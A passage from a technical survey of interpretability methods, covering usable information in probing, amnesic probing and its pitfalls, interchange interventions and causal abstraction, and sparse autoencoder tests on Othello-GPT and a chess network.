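A probe's loss can be low because the activations hold a lot of information, or because the probe has come close to the true probabilities. The lower bound still holds, but a researcher who compares two networks by their probes' losses cannot tell which explains the difference.

Zhu and Rudzicz recommend using a control and argue that Pimentel and colleagues' control functions are equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, in which the probe predicts random labels. In both methods, the researcher subtracts one loss from another, and the error in the result depends on the difference between two KL divergences. The error is small if the probe fits the real task and the control about equally well. When the randomisation is perfect, the errors of the two methods differ only by terms that do not depend on the activations.

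The equivalence requires a control function that destroys all information about the property, but the control functions in Pimentel and colleagues' experiments deliberately kept the word. The experimental support is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both methods, and the rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They describe this as high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one method gave similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. But all these correlations are close to zero, so the two methods will often favour different probes.

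### Usable information

Another response is to count only the information that a particular kind of observer can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. These have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone else.

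Xu and colleagues begin by choosing a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. The *usable information* is

I_V(A→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|A),

where H_V(S|A) is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach when it receives the activation, and H_V(S) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it is the amount by which the best linear probe improves on guessing from the overall frequencies.

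Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, so it can rise from one layer to the next. In the earlier example that no linear probe could classify, a square is black when the two input numbers, each 1 or −1, are equal and white when they differ. If all four inputs are equally likely, the colour has an entropy of 1 bit. The input determines the colour, so the mutual information is also 1 bit. But the best a linear probe can do is give each colour a probability of one half, because any weights that favour black at (1, 1) count against it just as strongly at (−1, −1). Its lowest loss is therefore 1 bit, equal to the entropy, so the information usable by a linear probe is zero.

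Now suppose a layer of the network does the work that the probe's hidden layer did in that example:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

The two black inputs become (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both white inputs become (0, 0). A linear probe can give the label "white" a score of 0 and the label "black" a score of k(a₁ + a₂ − 1), which is k for the black inputs and −k for the white ones. With k = 5, the loss is about 0.01 bits, and it approaches zero as k grows.

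| | Input | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Information about which of the four inputs occurred | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Mutual information with the colour | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information about the colour usable by a linear probe | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The layer has lost half a bit because it no longer distinguishes the two white inputs, but it has made the colour readable. By this measure, training can make a difference to a network even when the mutual information stays the same. So can the choice of labels. In Othello, the moves determine both the board and whose turn it is, so activations that preserve the moves also determine whether a disc is black and whether it is "mine". Yet linear probes on Othello-GPT did far better with "mine" labels than with colour labels.

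Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a more general case against applying the data processing inequality to learning systems. Their example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play using only the rules of its games and a short learning algorithm. Classical information theory implies that it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the algorithm are simple to describe and a computer with unlimited power could derive the rest. Finzi and colleagues argue that computation does create information for an observer with limited computing power.

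Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply to Pimentel and colleagues. They point out that giving every sentence a unique serial number would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does, but the numbers would be far less useful. They therefore measure usable information, concluding that the purpose of probing is not to estimate mutual information. To measure what the activation adds to a baseline, they compare a probe trained on the baseline alone with one trained on the baseline and the activation together.

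Giving the probe plain word vectors along with a layer's output can change how layers compare. In the language model ELMo, subtracting the score of a separate probe on the word vectors suggested that the first contextual layer held 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech than the word vectors did, and the second layer 0.16 bits more. When the probe on each layer also received the word vectors, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Much of the apparent decline between the two layers was therefore in information that the word vectors already supplied.

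Pimentel and Cotterell, who helped make the original argument, also revised it in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They call its conclusion "unintuitive" and propose a measure that depends on how much data the probe learns from. With very little data, the probe overfitted, so BERT's activations made less information available than a simple categorical model did. With unlimited data, the measure converges on usable information, or on mutual information if the probe's family includes the true probabilities.

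Usable information depends on the family of probes chosen, and the theory does not determine which family is right. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately leave this open and treat each choice as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property. If the family includes a probe that replays the game, a list of moves scores as highly as Othello-GPT. The amount of information alone therefore cannot distinguish a network that represents the board from one that only passes along the moves needed to work it out. Drawing that distinction requires looking at the form of the information or at what the network does with it.

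## The view that only information the network uses counts

A network may ignore information that a probe can read, so some researchers count a property as represented only if the network's output depends on it. They therefore require evidence from intervention experiments. These experiments also have weaknesses, some of which closely resemble the problems with probes.

### Properties the task does not need

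In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task in which a property could not help, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, in which a network is given two sentences and must classify the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. Tense can matter here, since "she is leaving" does not follow from "she left". From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, a standard dataset, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense was constant in these pairs, information about it could not improve the network's answers. They made similar sets in which every subject or every object was singular, and they trained comparison networks on equally large samples of the full dataset.

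The probes did about as well either way. In one of the designs, a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, a probe told past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-only training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. For telling singular from plural subjects, the figures were 78.8% and 79.5%. The verbs in the tense probe's test sentences did not occur in its training sentences, so it had not memorised which words go with which tense.

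Much of the information had come from the networks' pretrained GloVe word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, probe accuracy on tense for networks trained on all of MultiNLI fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Tense was still decodable above chance, and past-only training, which made tense useless for the task, changed the accuracy very little.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the probed information was clearly irrelevant. The network received two strings made of the letters a and b and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted a c, which did not affect the answer, at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. The probe did worse when the network's vectors were smaller, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly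 because they have room for it.

This shows that a probe cannot determine whether Othello-GPT uses the board. It does not show that the network ignores the board, since the board determines which moves are legal. Ravichander and colleagues suggest suppressing a property and measuring the network's accuracy. They note that unchanged accuracy means the network did not need the property, but that a drop does not prove the property was important, because suppressing it may have done other damage.

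### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a method. They train a linear probe for a property and delete from every activation the part that the probe reads. For a single direction w of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

If the activation is (3, 4) and the probe reads the direction (1, 0), deleting that direction leaves (0, 4). One deletion is rarely enough, because other directions may carry the same information. The researchers therefore train a new probe on the altered activations, delete what it reads, and repeat until a linear probe's accuracy is at most about one percentage point above that of always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure how much worse it does at its own task.

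They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, which predicts words. When the input included the word BERT had to predict, it was right about 94% of the time before any deletion. Because deleting any directions might reduce accuracy, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Always guessing the commonest label (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) |
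|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a network contains but does not use. A probe found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, yet deleting that information did not hurt BERT's predictions at all. By contrast, deleting information about part of speech (12 labels) lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by over 30 points, while random deletion lowered it by under five.

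The errors were also what one would expect if BERT had lost information about part of speech. In a harder version of the test, which hid the word from BERT, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and the random deletion did nearly as much harm. With the word hidden, accuracy fell to 4.7% in both cases. Elazar and colleagues count a property as used only if deleting it does more harm than the random deletion, so this test gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations to guess hidden words.

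A finding that a network doesn't use a property also applies only to the layer tested. When words were hidden from BERT, deleting information about phrase boundaries from the middle layers did reduce accuracy, so BERT may have stopped using that information before the last layer. Part of speech mattered most around the third layer and at the twelfth, although probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network. The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore a poor guide to where the network uses a property.

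Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy for a property and the damage from deleting that property from the network's activations, though they tested only six properties, so only a very strong relationship would have shown up. Belinkov contrasts this with a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, which improved the model's subject-verb agreement. The two studies are compatible, because probes can sometimes find information that the network uses even though their accuracy does not indicate when they have.

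### When the deletion takes the wrong thing

Amnesic probing relies on the probe to identify the part of the activation that carries the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can pick the wrong part even under ideal conditions, where separate coordinates hold the property and the information for the main task, and the property's coordinates are enough to predict it perfectly. A linear probe may still give weight to the main-task coordinates if the property and the main-task information are correlated in the data.

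In their illustration, a classifier predicts a person's profession from an activation that also records gender. Suppose the activation is (m, g), where the sign of m gives the profession and the sign of g gives the gender. The data consist of four people at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3). A probe for gender could classify everyone correctly using g alone, with the closest people at a distance of 1 from its boundary. But many training methods favour the boundary with the widest margin, and the direction (1, 1) puts everyone at a distance of 1.41. A probe trained this way therefore learns to use m + g.

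Deleting that direction turns (m, g) into

((m − g)/2, (g − m)/2).

The profession classifier used only m and was always right. After the deletion, its input is (m − g)/2, which depends on gender and is zero for the people at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), who have different professions. Accuracy falls, so someone using amnesic probing would conclude that the classifier had relied on gender, when it depends on gender only because of the deletion.

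Kumar and colleagues tested this on real text. They trained classifiers on examples in which a property never varied, to ensure that the classifiers ignored it. On MultiNLI, they then removed information about negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which tend to occur in contradictions. Repeated removal reduced the classifier to guessing whenever the property was correlated with the task in the probe's data. Accuracy fell below 60% on two sets of tweets, where the properties were the author's gender and race.

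Stopping the deletions early does not solve the problem. In a synthetic task with a fairly strong correlation, the main classifier's accuracy dropped only after several deletions. By then, changing the property in the input moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the deletions began.

Random deletion does not guard against this, because random directions are not especially likely to overlap with the information the task needs. Elazar and colleagues' other check is more relevant. After deleting a property, they gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. If the deletion had removed only part of speech, restoring part of speech should restore performance, and with 12 part-of-speech labels, accuracy recovered to 97.3%. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the deletion had removed other information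 too. The check is imperfect, since the retrained layer may have learned to work around unrelated damage, but it makes the part-of-speech result more credible than the others.

### Swapping values between two runs

A fall in accuracy is a weak prediction to test, because many changes to a network produce one. The Othello edits tested a more specific prediction, since each edited board implied a particular list of legal moves. *Causal abstraction* generalises this kind of test. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be following, with intermediate variables, and checks whether changing the network's supposed copy of a variable has the same effect as changing that variable in the algorithm.

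Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study a task that makes the method easy to follow. The network receives two pairs of items, say colours, and must output "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. One possible algorithm first computes whether the left pair matches, stores the answer, and then checks whether the right pair gives the same answer.

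To test it, the researcher runs the network on a *source* input and saves the part of the activation that supposedly holds the stored answer. The researcher then runs the network on a *base* input, overwrites the same part with the saved values, and lets the run finish. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*.

| | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
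| Base: red, red, blue, green | Yes | No | No |
| Source: red, blue, green, green | No | Yes | No |
| Base, with the source's left answer | No | No | Yes |

If the network follows the algorithm, its output should change to "yes". Neither input gives "yes" by itself, so the network cannot pass the test by repeating the source's output. The swap can also distinguish between algorithms. If the saved part held the first colour instead of the answer about the pair, the output should not change, because the first colour is red in both inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps, over many pairs of inputs, for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

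The variable will seldom occupy numbers of its own, so the researcher needs an *alignment map*, φ, that rearranges the activation to put the variable in known places. After the swap, the inverse map turns the result back into an ordinary activation. Suppose φ is the rotation

φ(h) = (0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂, −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂),

and the variable is the first of the two new numbers. A base activation of (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), and a source activation of (−11, 2) becomes (−5, 10). Swapping only the first number gives (−5, 0), which the inverse map turns into (−3, −4). Everything else about the base run stays as it was.

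Geiger and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search*, which finds such a rotation automatically. It adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. This removes the need for a probe, but the search selects whatever produces the desired effect, which may not be the variable the network was using.

### Edits that act through a dormant pathway

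Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that a swap can have exactly the predicted effect without changing the information the network normally uses. Such a swap combines two unrelated directions, which they call *disconnected* and *dormant*. The value along the disconnected direction differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The value along the dormant direction is the same for both inputs but would affect the output if it changed.

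A network with three numbers in its activation is enough to show the effect. Suppose that a feature x, which is 1 or −1, produces the activation (x, 0, x), and that the output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output is always x. The network gets it from the third number, since it ignores the first, and the second is always zero. Now take a base run with x = −1 and a source run with x = 1, and swap along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves the third number out altogether. The rule is

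h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v.

The two projections are 0.71 and −0.71, so the rule adds (1, 1, 0) to the base activation of (−1, 0, −1). The result is (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 − 1 = 1, as if the swap had changed the feature. But the third number, which normally determines the output, is still −1. The output changed because the swap used the first number's difference between the runs to change the second number, which the network normally leaves at zero.

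Makelov and colleagues found this in a language model on a task called indirect object identification. Given a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction inside one MLP layer that seemed to carry the positions of the names. But Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how the model does the task and concluded that this layer contributed almost nothing.

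They expect the problem mainly inside MLP layers. The matrix that maps the hidden activations there back to the smaller residual stream sends many directions to zero, so there are plenty of disconnected directions to combine with a dormant one. Swaps in the residual stream are less prone to this problem. There, they found a direction for the same position information and confirmed its role by tracing what other components did with it.

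The same mechanism may explain why researchers can change a fact that a language model reports by editing a layer where the fact does not seem to be stored, as Hase and colleagues found. The edit is a small change to one weight matrix, and Makelov and colleagues showed that such edits are nearly equivalent to swaps along one direction. An edit could therefore change the answer by activating a dormant pathway, even if the original fact is stored elsewhere.

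Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject Makelov and colleagues' diagnosis. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive explanations that researchers would want to accept. They also attribute the cases Makelov and colleagues found to how the directions were trained and evaluated. They still credit the examples with advancing the field.

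Part of the disagreement is over what to call a representation. Makelov and colleagues point out that the same situation can be described as two directions that both carry the variable and whose effects normally cancel, until a swap along one of them upsets the balance. On that description, the swapped direction is a real representation, though the pair has no net effect in ordinary runs. They find this description implausible because their argument would then imply a perfectly balanced pair in nearly every MLP layer that lies between two components exchanging a feature. On either description, a successful swap shows that the direction *can* control the output, but showing that it normally does takes further evidence.

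The Othello edits are less vulnerable to this problem because they changed the residual stream, and the vector-addition version involved no search for directions that would change the moves.

### With an unrestricted map, any algorithm fits

Most work on causal abstraction uses linear alignment maps, but nothing in the definition requires this. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

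- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Each layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, for each possible output there is some activation that would lead the rest of the network to produce it.
- The network has enough layers and numbers to give each variable of the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one number to spare in every layer.
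- The network gives the correct output on every input.

The theorem covers swaps whose values come from runs on real inputs, the kind researchers usually test. The assumption about keeping inputs distinct is close to what Nikolaou and colleagues proved for GPT-style transformers. The assumption about outputs can fail in principle, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice.

The proof constructs a map for each layer in turn. Every input has its own activation, so in the colour task the map can identify a particular activation as coming from "red, red, blue, green". It then runs the proposed algorithm on that input, writes "yes, the left pair matches" into the place reserved for the variable, and stores the input in the remaining space. So far this resembles a probe that recovers the list of moves and replays the game.

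When a swap changes the stored answer to "no" and the record implies that the algorithm would now answer "yes", the inverse map returns an activation from which the rest of the network outputs "yes". The third assumption guarantees that one exists. Because activations are real numbers and the inputs are countable, every combination can have its own activation, as an invertible map requires. The swap then has the predicted effect for every pair of inputs, whatever the network was doing. The construction requires only that the network keeps inputs apart and can produce each output when given a suitable activation.

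A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps. They used *reversible residual networks*, which can compute complicated functions but always have an inverse. On the colour task (with lists of four numbers in place of colours), linear maps worked well in the early layers of a small trained network and much worse in the third. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared, so whether the network seems to have stopped using the variables by the third layer depends on the type of map. A nonlinear map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

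Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. They used the task with Juana and Kristi and an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learn the task. But the nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy at every size when the weights were randomly initialised, although no model can do the task or produce sensible text in that state. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network gives correct answers.

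They tracked the largest of these models through training and found that simpler maps could reach a perfect score as training went on. The model began to do the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

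This pattern makes sense if the map and the network each do part of the computation. Before training, the map has to find the names, compare their order and bring about the right answer. As the network learns to do these things, the map has less left to do. The map's score alone doesn't show how much each contributes, just as a powerful probe's accuracy doesn't. Interventions therefore need a limit on complexity for the same reason probes do, even though researchers turned to them partly to avoid the argument over how complex a probe may be.

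The theorem does not guarantee that a learned map will succeed. On the colour task, none of the maps did better than about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first item, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear map being too small. Accuracy on the language task was low when the test sentences used different names from the map's training sentences. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore one way to detect a map that has learned a rule for particular names instead of finding a variable that the network uses for names in general.

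Sutter and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the limit. They suggest linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. The linear map's results closely matched the model's progress, which they think intuitively favours linear storage, though they say they cannot justify this formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so it too may have been computing part of the answer.

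By this standard, the vector-addition edits to Othello-GPT are fairly tightly constrained, because a fixed direction does not depend on the moves played in the game.

### One set of board directions for several games

A restricted intervention is more informative when it works in a setting it wasn't fitted to. *MetaOthello* tests this by training single transformers on two versions of Othello at once. In one version, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs are removed from the board, and a player may move next to any disc of their own colour. The same sequence of moves can therefore lead to different boards under different rules.

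The study trained separate linear probes on the two versions in each pair of games and used them to edit the network's representation of the board by vector addition. Probes from the standard game changed the network's moves in the other version nearly as well as that version's own probes did. The network therefore seems to use much the same directions for both boards, though nothing obvious required this.

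How surprising this is depends on the pair. For NoMidFlip, the two sets of probe directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers, so exchanging them could make little difference. For DelFlank, the similarity was only about 0.67. Pushing an activation along a direction with that similarity still moves it two-thirds as far along the correct one, and the study used large pushes at all eight layers at once, which it acknowledges may be stronger than necessary. It also trained each network only once, so it did not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

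A third variant, Iago, keeps the standard rules but scrambles the square labels, so that a token stands for a different square than in the standard game. The two sets of directions looked unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03, the same as for random probes. After the best possible rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98.

A rotation of a 512-dimensional space is itself a flexible way to align two sets of directions. There are only 192 directions to match, three for each square, and directions in so large a space tend to be nearly perpendicular, so it is easy to turn one set roughly onto another. In the study, applying the same procedure to random probes raised their similarity to 0.68. The meaningful baseline for 0.98 is therefore 0.68 rather than 0.03, which makes the difference much smaller, though still large.

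A stricter test used a single rotation for all layers, fitted to the activations of paired games and then applied to new games. The study gave the network a game in the standard labels, rotated its activations at one layer, and scored its predictions of the next move in Iago's labels. A score of 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means guessing. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9 because the network gave high probabilities to wrong moves. With the rotation at any of the first seven layers, the score was close to that of an ordinary run. This is good evidence that the later layers process the same kind of board whichever labels are used for the moves, because a fixed rotation cannot compute a position or retrieve a stored game.

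The networks also have to infer which game's rules apply. When a list of moves was legal in both the standard game and NoMidFlip, linear probes on the fifth to eighth layers could estimate how likely each game was with about 90% fidelity. Pushing the fifth layer's activation towards NoMidFlip shifted the network's predictions towards moves that fit NoMidFlip's rules, but it barely affected how well probes could read NoMidFlip's board in later layers, even on squares where the two boards differed. The probes on later layers were needed to show that the push had changed which rules the network applied, because someone who saw only the moves might have concluded that it had replaced one board with the other.

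## The view that sparse autoencoders find the network's own variables

A researcher who trains a probe or an alignment map chooses in advance which variable to look for. Training then adjusts hundreds of weights until something in the activations matches that variable, so a good match may be due in large part to the training. A sparse autoencoder is not given the board state, and its loss function does not reward finding knights or discs. If one of its features is active exactly when the player to move has a knight on f3, supporters of this view take that as independent evidence that "knight on f3" is one of the network's own variables.

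Matching an autoencoder feature to a state of a square relies much less on the labels than training a linear probe does. For each state, a probe fits 512 weights and a constant to the labels. With an autoencoder, a researcher uses the labels only to choose one feature out of, say, 4,096 and one of ten thresholds for calling it active, which takes roughly sixteen yes-or-no answers to specify. A choice this small is very unlikely to produce a close match over thousands of positions by luck. But a feature could also match closely because the property follows from something superficial, such as the move number, so researchers still need an untrained network for comparison.

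Anthropic (2023) argued for using sparse autoencoders on language models. Understanding a network through its parts requires identifying the right parts first, and single neurons looked unsuitable because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. If superposition is the cause, an autoencoder with a large enough dictionary should be able to give each meaning its own feature.

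Work on Othello provided some early support. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a separate dictionary on the output of every attention and MLP step in a small Othello network, so that each feature describes something one step adds to the residual stream. In the first layer, they found features that were active when the latest move was on a particular square and captured a disc in a particular direction. In the middle layers, they found features for the contents of single squares. They report that the dictionaries contained every type of feature that probes had found. But a type counts as found even if it appears for only a few squares, so this result doesn't show how much of the board an autoencoder recovers.

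### Nine features out of 180

In early 2024, one researcher tested how well linear probes recover the board state from a newly trained Othello-GPT. The network was the same size as the original but was trained on only 640,000 games, and it had a 5% error rate in predicting legal moves. Probes at the sixth layer misclassified 10% of squares. For each of the 192 combinations of a square and a state, the researcher used the probe to score that state against the other two and measured the AUROC, the chance that a position with the state scores higher than one without it. The AUROC was above 0.9 for all the combinations except the 12 involving the four central squares.

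The researcher then trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the same layer and checked whether any of its features did as well as the probes on those 180 targets. Only 9 had an AUROC above 0.9, and all 9 indicated that a square was empty. The best feature for identifying a disc's owner reached 0.86, on a corner square. The best for any other square reached 0.83.

Corners and empty squares are easy to work out from which moves each player has made, and a disc in a corner never changes colour. The autoencoder had mostly missed the squares whose state depends on captures, which are the squares that make Othello-GPT an interesting test.

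Ten training runs that differed only in their random starting weights and data order gave a similar pattern, with accurate features clustered in the ring of squares around the centre and in the corners. The corners were also the only squares where any run produced a feature that accurately indicated which player's disc was there. The researcher suggested that the inner ring stands out because players can move there from the start of the game, but did not test this.

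Some of the shortfall came from the setup of the autoencoder, which at first used the same weights for its encoder and decoder. When the researcher used separate weights and an earlier layer, the total rose from 9 to 33 of 180, though the ring between the innermost squares and the edge remained almost empty. One critic also suspected that the autoencoders needed 10 to 100 times more training data. The weaker Othello-GPT is a less likely explanation, because a separate team trained autoencoders on the original network at the same layer and reported very similar results.

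A more basic objection is that a network need not use one feature per square. Its task is to predict legal moves, which it might do with features for lines or clusters of discs. An autoencoder that found those features would be working correctly, even if none of them matched a square.

The researcher answered that saying this concedes the main point. Probes and edits show that Othello-GPT represents the board in terms people use. The autoencoder found features that people can interpret, but most of them did not describe that board. Someone who had only the autoencoder could have examined many interpretable features without learning that the network tracks individual squares.

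### Why a sparsity penalty favours combinations

One feature in the 2024 test was active when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs, and more weakly active when the squares from E2 to E6 did. An autoencoder might produce features like this one whatever the network does.

Suppose a network represents discs on two neighbouring squares by the perpendicular directions a and b, each of length 1. When both discs are present, the activation is a + b. An autoencoder with one feature per square reconstructs it with two strengths of 1, which add up to 2. An autoencoder with a feature for the pair, in the direction (a + b)/√2, needs a single strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the sparsity penalty favours the pair. For a line of n discs, a single combined feature reduces the penalty from n to √n, or from 5 to about 2.24 for five discs. A Top-k autoencoder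 has the same bias, because a combined feature takes up one of its k places instead of n.

There are far more combinations of discs than any dictionary has room for, so only the common ones are worth including. Which ones are common depends on the games as well as on the network. The features for single squares may then disappear. A dictionary with one feature for "disc a with disc b" and another for "disc a without disc b" can reconstruct every position that contains disc a, yet neither feature is active in all of them. This could happen even if the network stored the two squares separately.

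Othello is an awkward case because its board is not sparse. Every square is always empty, "mine" or "yours", so a dictionary with one feature for each state of each square would have 64 of its 192 features active in every position. In the 2024 test, about 122 of the autoencoder's 1,024 features were active at a time, so it had room for such a dictionary, but training produced a different one.

The network may also use combinations of squares itself. *I trained OthelloGPT-small, a 600k param model that predicts legal next moves* suggests that a transformer would make the best use of its parallel structure by building up representations of compound board patterns. This is plausible, since a move's legality depends on whole lines of discs. Another researcher who trained autoencoders on the original Othello-GPT found features for single squares mostly in the middle layers, and features for groups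 of nearby squares in the later layers, where the network is close to choosing a move.

A feature for a line of white discs could reflect a variable in the network, or it could exist only because it lowers the autoencoder's sparsity penalty. The inputs that activate the feature would look the same in either case, so inspecting them cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Scoring features on whole boards

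Karvonen and colleagues designed a test that gives credit for combinations. They trained over 500 autoencoders each on Othello-GPT and a chess network, using the residual stream after the sixth layer and dictionaries of 4,096 or 8,192 features. They looked for 768 properties in chess, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and 128 in Othello, for "mine" and "yours" on each square. They left out empty squares, which accounted for all nine successes in the first run of the earlier test.

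A feature counts as "on" when its strength is above a set fraction of its highest observed value. The researchers tried fractions from 0 to 0.9, and the best was usually 0.2 or less. They compared each feature with each property using the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of positions with the feature on that have the property, and recall is the share of positions with the property that have the feature on.

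Their first measure, *coverage*, takes the F1 score of the best single feature for each property and averages these scores over all properties. A coverage of 1 would mean that every property had a feature that matched it perfectly.

*Board reconstruction* uses many features together. On 1,000 games, the researchers found every feature whose precision for a property was at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that the property was present whenever any of those features was on. They calculated an F1 score for each reconstructed board and averaged the scores. Because they selected features by precision alone, a feature that is on for only a few of the positions with a knight on f3 can still contribute.

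Suppose that 400 of 1,000 positions have a white knight on f3, and that an autoencoder has three relevant features. Feature A is on when there is also a pawn on e4, feature B is on for most positions where White has also castled, and feature C is on for many positions where White has developed the kingside pieces. A and B are on together in 36 positions.

| Rule for predicting the knight | Positions selected | With the knight | Precision | Recall | F1 |
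|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is on | 160 | 160 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| B is on | 200 | 196 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| C is on | 500 | 350 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| A or B is on | 324 | 320 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Coverage would use C, the best single feature, and score this property 0.78. Board reconstruction would discard C as too imprecise and predict the knight whenever A or B is on, which gives a score of 0.88 on these positions. Feature A would also help predict the pawn on e4.

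Real features behave this way too. When chess feature 172 was on at all, there was a white knight on f3 98% of the time and a black bishop on g4 79% of the time. The figure for the bishop rose to 98% when the feature was above half its maximum strength. At that threshold, the rule would use one feature to place two pieces that may belong to the same opening.

The table gives the best scores that Karvonen and colleagues obtained, with linear probes and autoencoders on untrained networks for comparison.

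| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An appendix to the study gives lower chess scores for autoencoders, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, so the size of the gap between autoencoders and probes in chess is uncertain.

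Coverage is much lower than reconstruction in both games, as one would expect if the dictionaries contain many features for configurations. The low coverage is also compatible with the earlier result of 33 out of 180, which came from a test that required a single feature to identify a state almost by itself. By a similar standard, the newer autoencoders are still only about halfway to a perfect score. The biggest change is that Karvonen and colleagues let features for configurations jointly identify a state. They also used larger dictionaries and a better-trained network, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

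One interpretation of the remaining gap is that autoencoders miss some of the information in the network. Part of the gap may instead come from the rule used to reconstruct the board, which cannot weigh one feature against another. A small classifier trained on the features might recover more of the board, but that classifier would itself be a probe.

The low scores on untrained networks are important because some features of a board are easy to guess. Early in a chess game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a feature that tracks only the position in the text can place many of them. Karvonen and colleagues tested an autoencoder on the chess network's first layer, which contains very little information about the board. It scored 0.52 for reconstruction when they included pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when they excluded them, as they did for the main results.

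They also tried properties that describe a chess position as a whole.

| Property | Linear probe | Autoencoder reconstruction | Autoencoder reconstruction, untrained network |
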